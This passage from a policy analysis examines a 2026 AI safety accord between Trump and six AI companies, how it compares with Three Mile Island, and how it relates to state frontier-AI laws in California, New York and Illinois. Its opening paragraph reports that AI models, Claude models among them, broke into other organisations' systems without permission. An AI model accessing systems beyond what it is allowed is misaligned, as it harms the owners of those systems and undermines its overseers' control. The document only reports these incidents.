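Security incidents were one source of that pressure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) linked the accord's wording to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents. The first layer of the accord specifically tells companies to stop their models from breaking into systems. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal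 warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The incidents probably affected the accord's contents as well as its timing, as the clause on hacking suggests. But they led only to audits by a firm of the company's choice, whereas Three Mile Island led to compulsory inspections of every American reactor. No reported AI incident came close to the damage or public alarm of a reactor meltdown. A federal regulator also backed the nuclear inspectors, while Trump was telling AI companies to police themselves.

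State laws were the other source of pressure:

| State | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |

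*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York requirements, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audits, the first that any state has required. A first violation in New York can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold, and far less for the signatories, so a company may worry more about damage to its reputation than about the fine.

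These laws make the accord less impressive. Large developers will need outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 regardless of what they promised Trump, so the accord mainly makes them hire auditors sooner. It may not make any audit happen sooner, since the December deadlines don't include a date for completing one. The accord's omission of incident reports also matters less than it would have a year earlier, because California already requires them and New York soon will. For the same reason, the Authority's plan for common reporting rules would do more to make reporting consistent than to add a new duty.

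The state laws explain the accord's contents better than its timing. Illinois passed its audit law in July, and California's had been in force for nine months, but the six companies signed only after the summer's incidents and the public calls for a slowdown. The companies may also have hoped that a national pledge would discourage stricter federal rules. The theory of self-regulation predicts that an industry will do just enough to forestall a law, but no report of the negotiations establishes that this was the companies' motive.

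The deadlines are weak evidence that outside pressure strengthened the accord, because the companies might have set dates anyway as a routine next step. The accord's score rose from 3 to 5 between September and December, while its six members stayed the same. During that time, Trump created the task force, two more state laws came closer to taking effect, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Transformer*'s *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Differences among the members can't account for the change in score, since Nvidia and Meta were as unlike Anthropic in December as in September.
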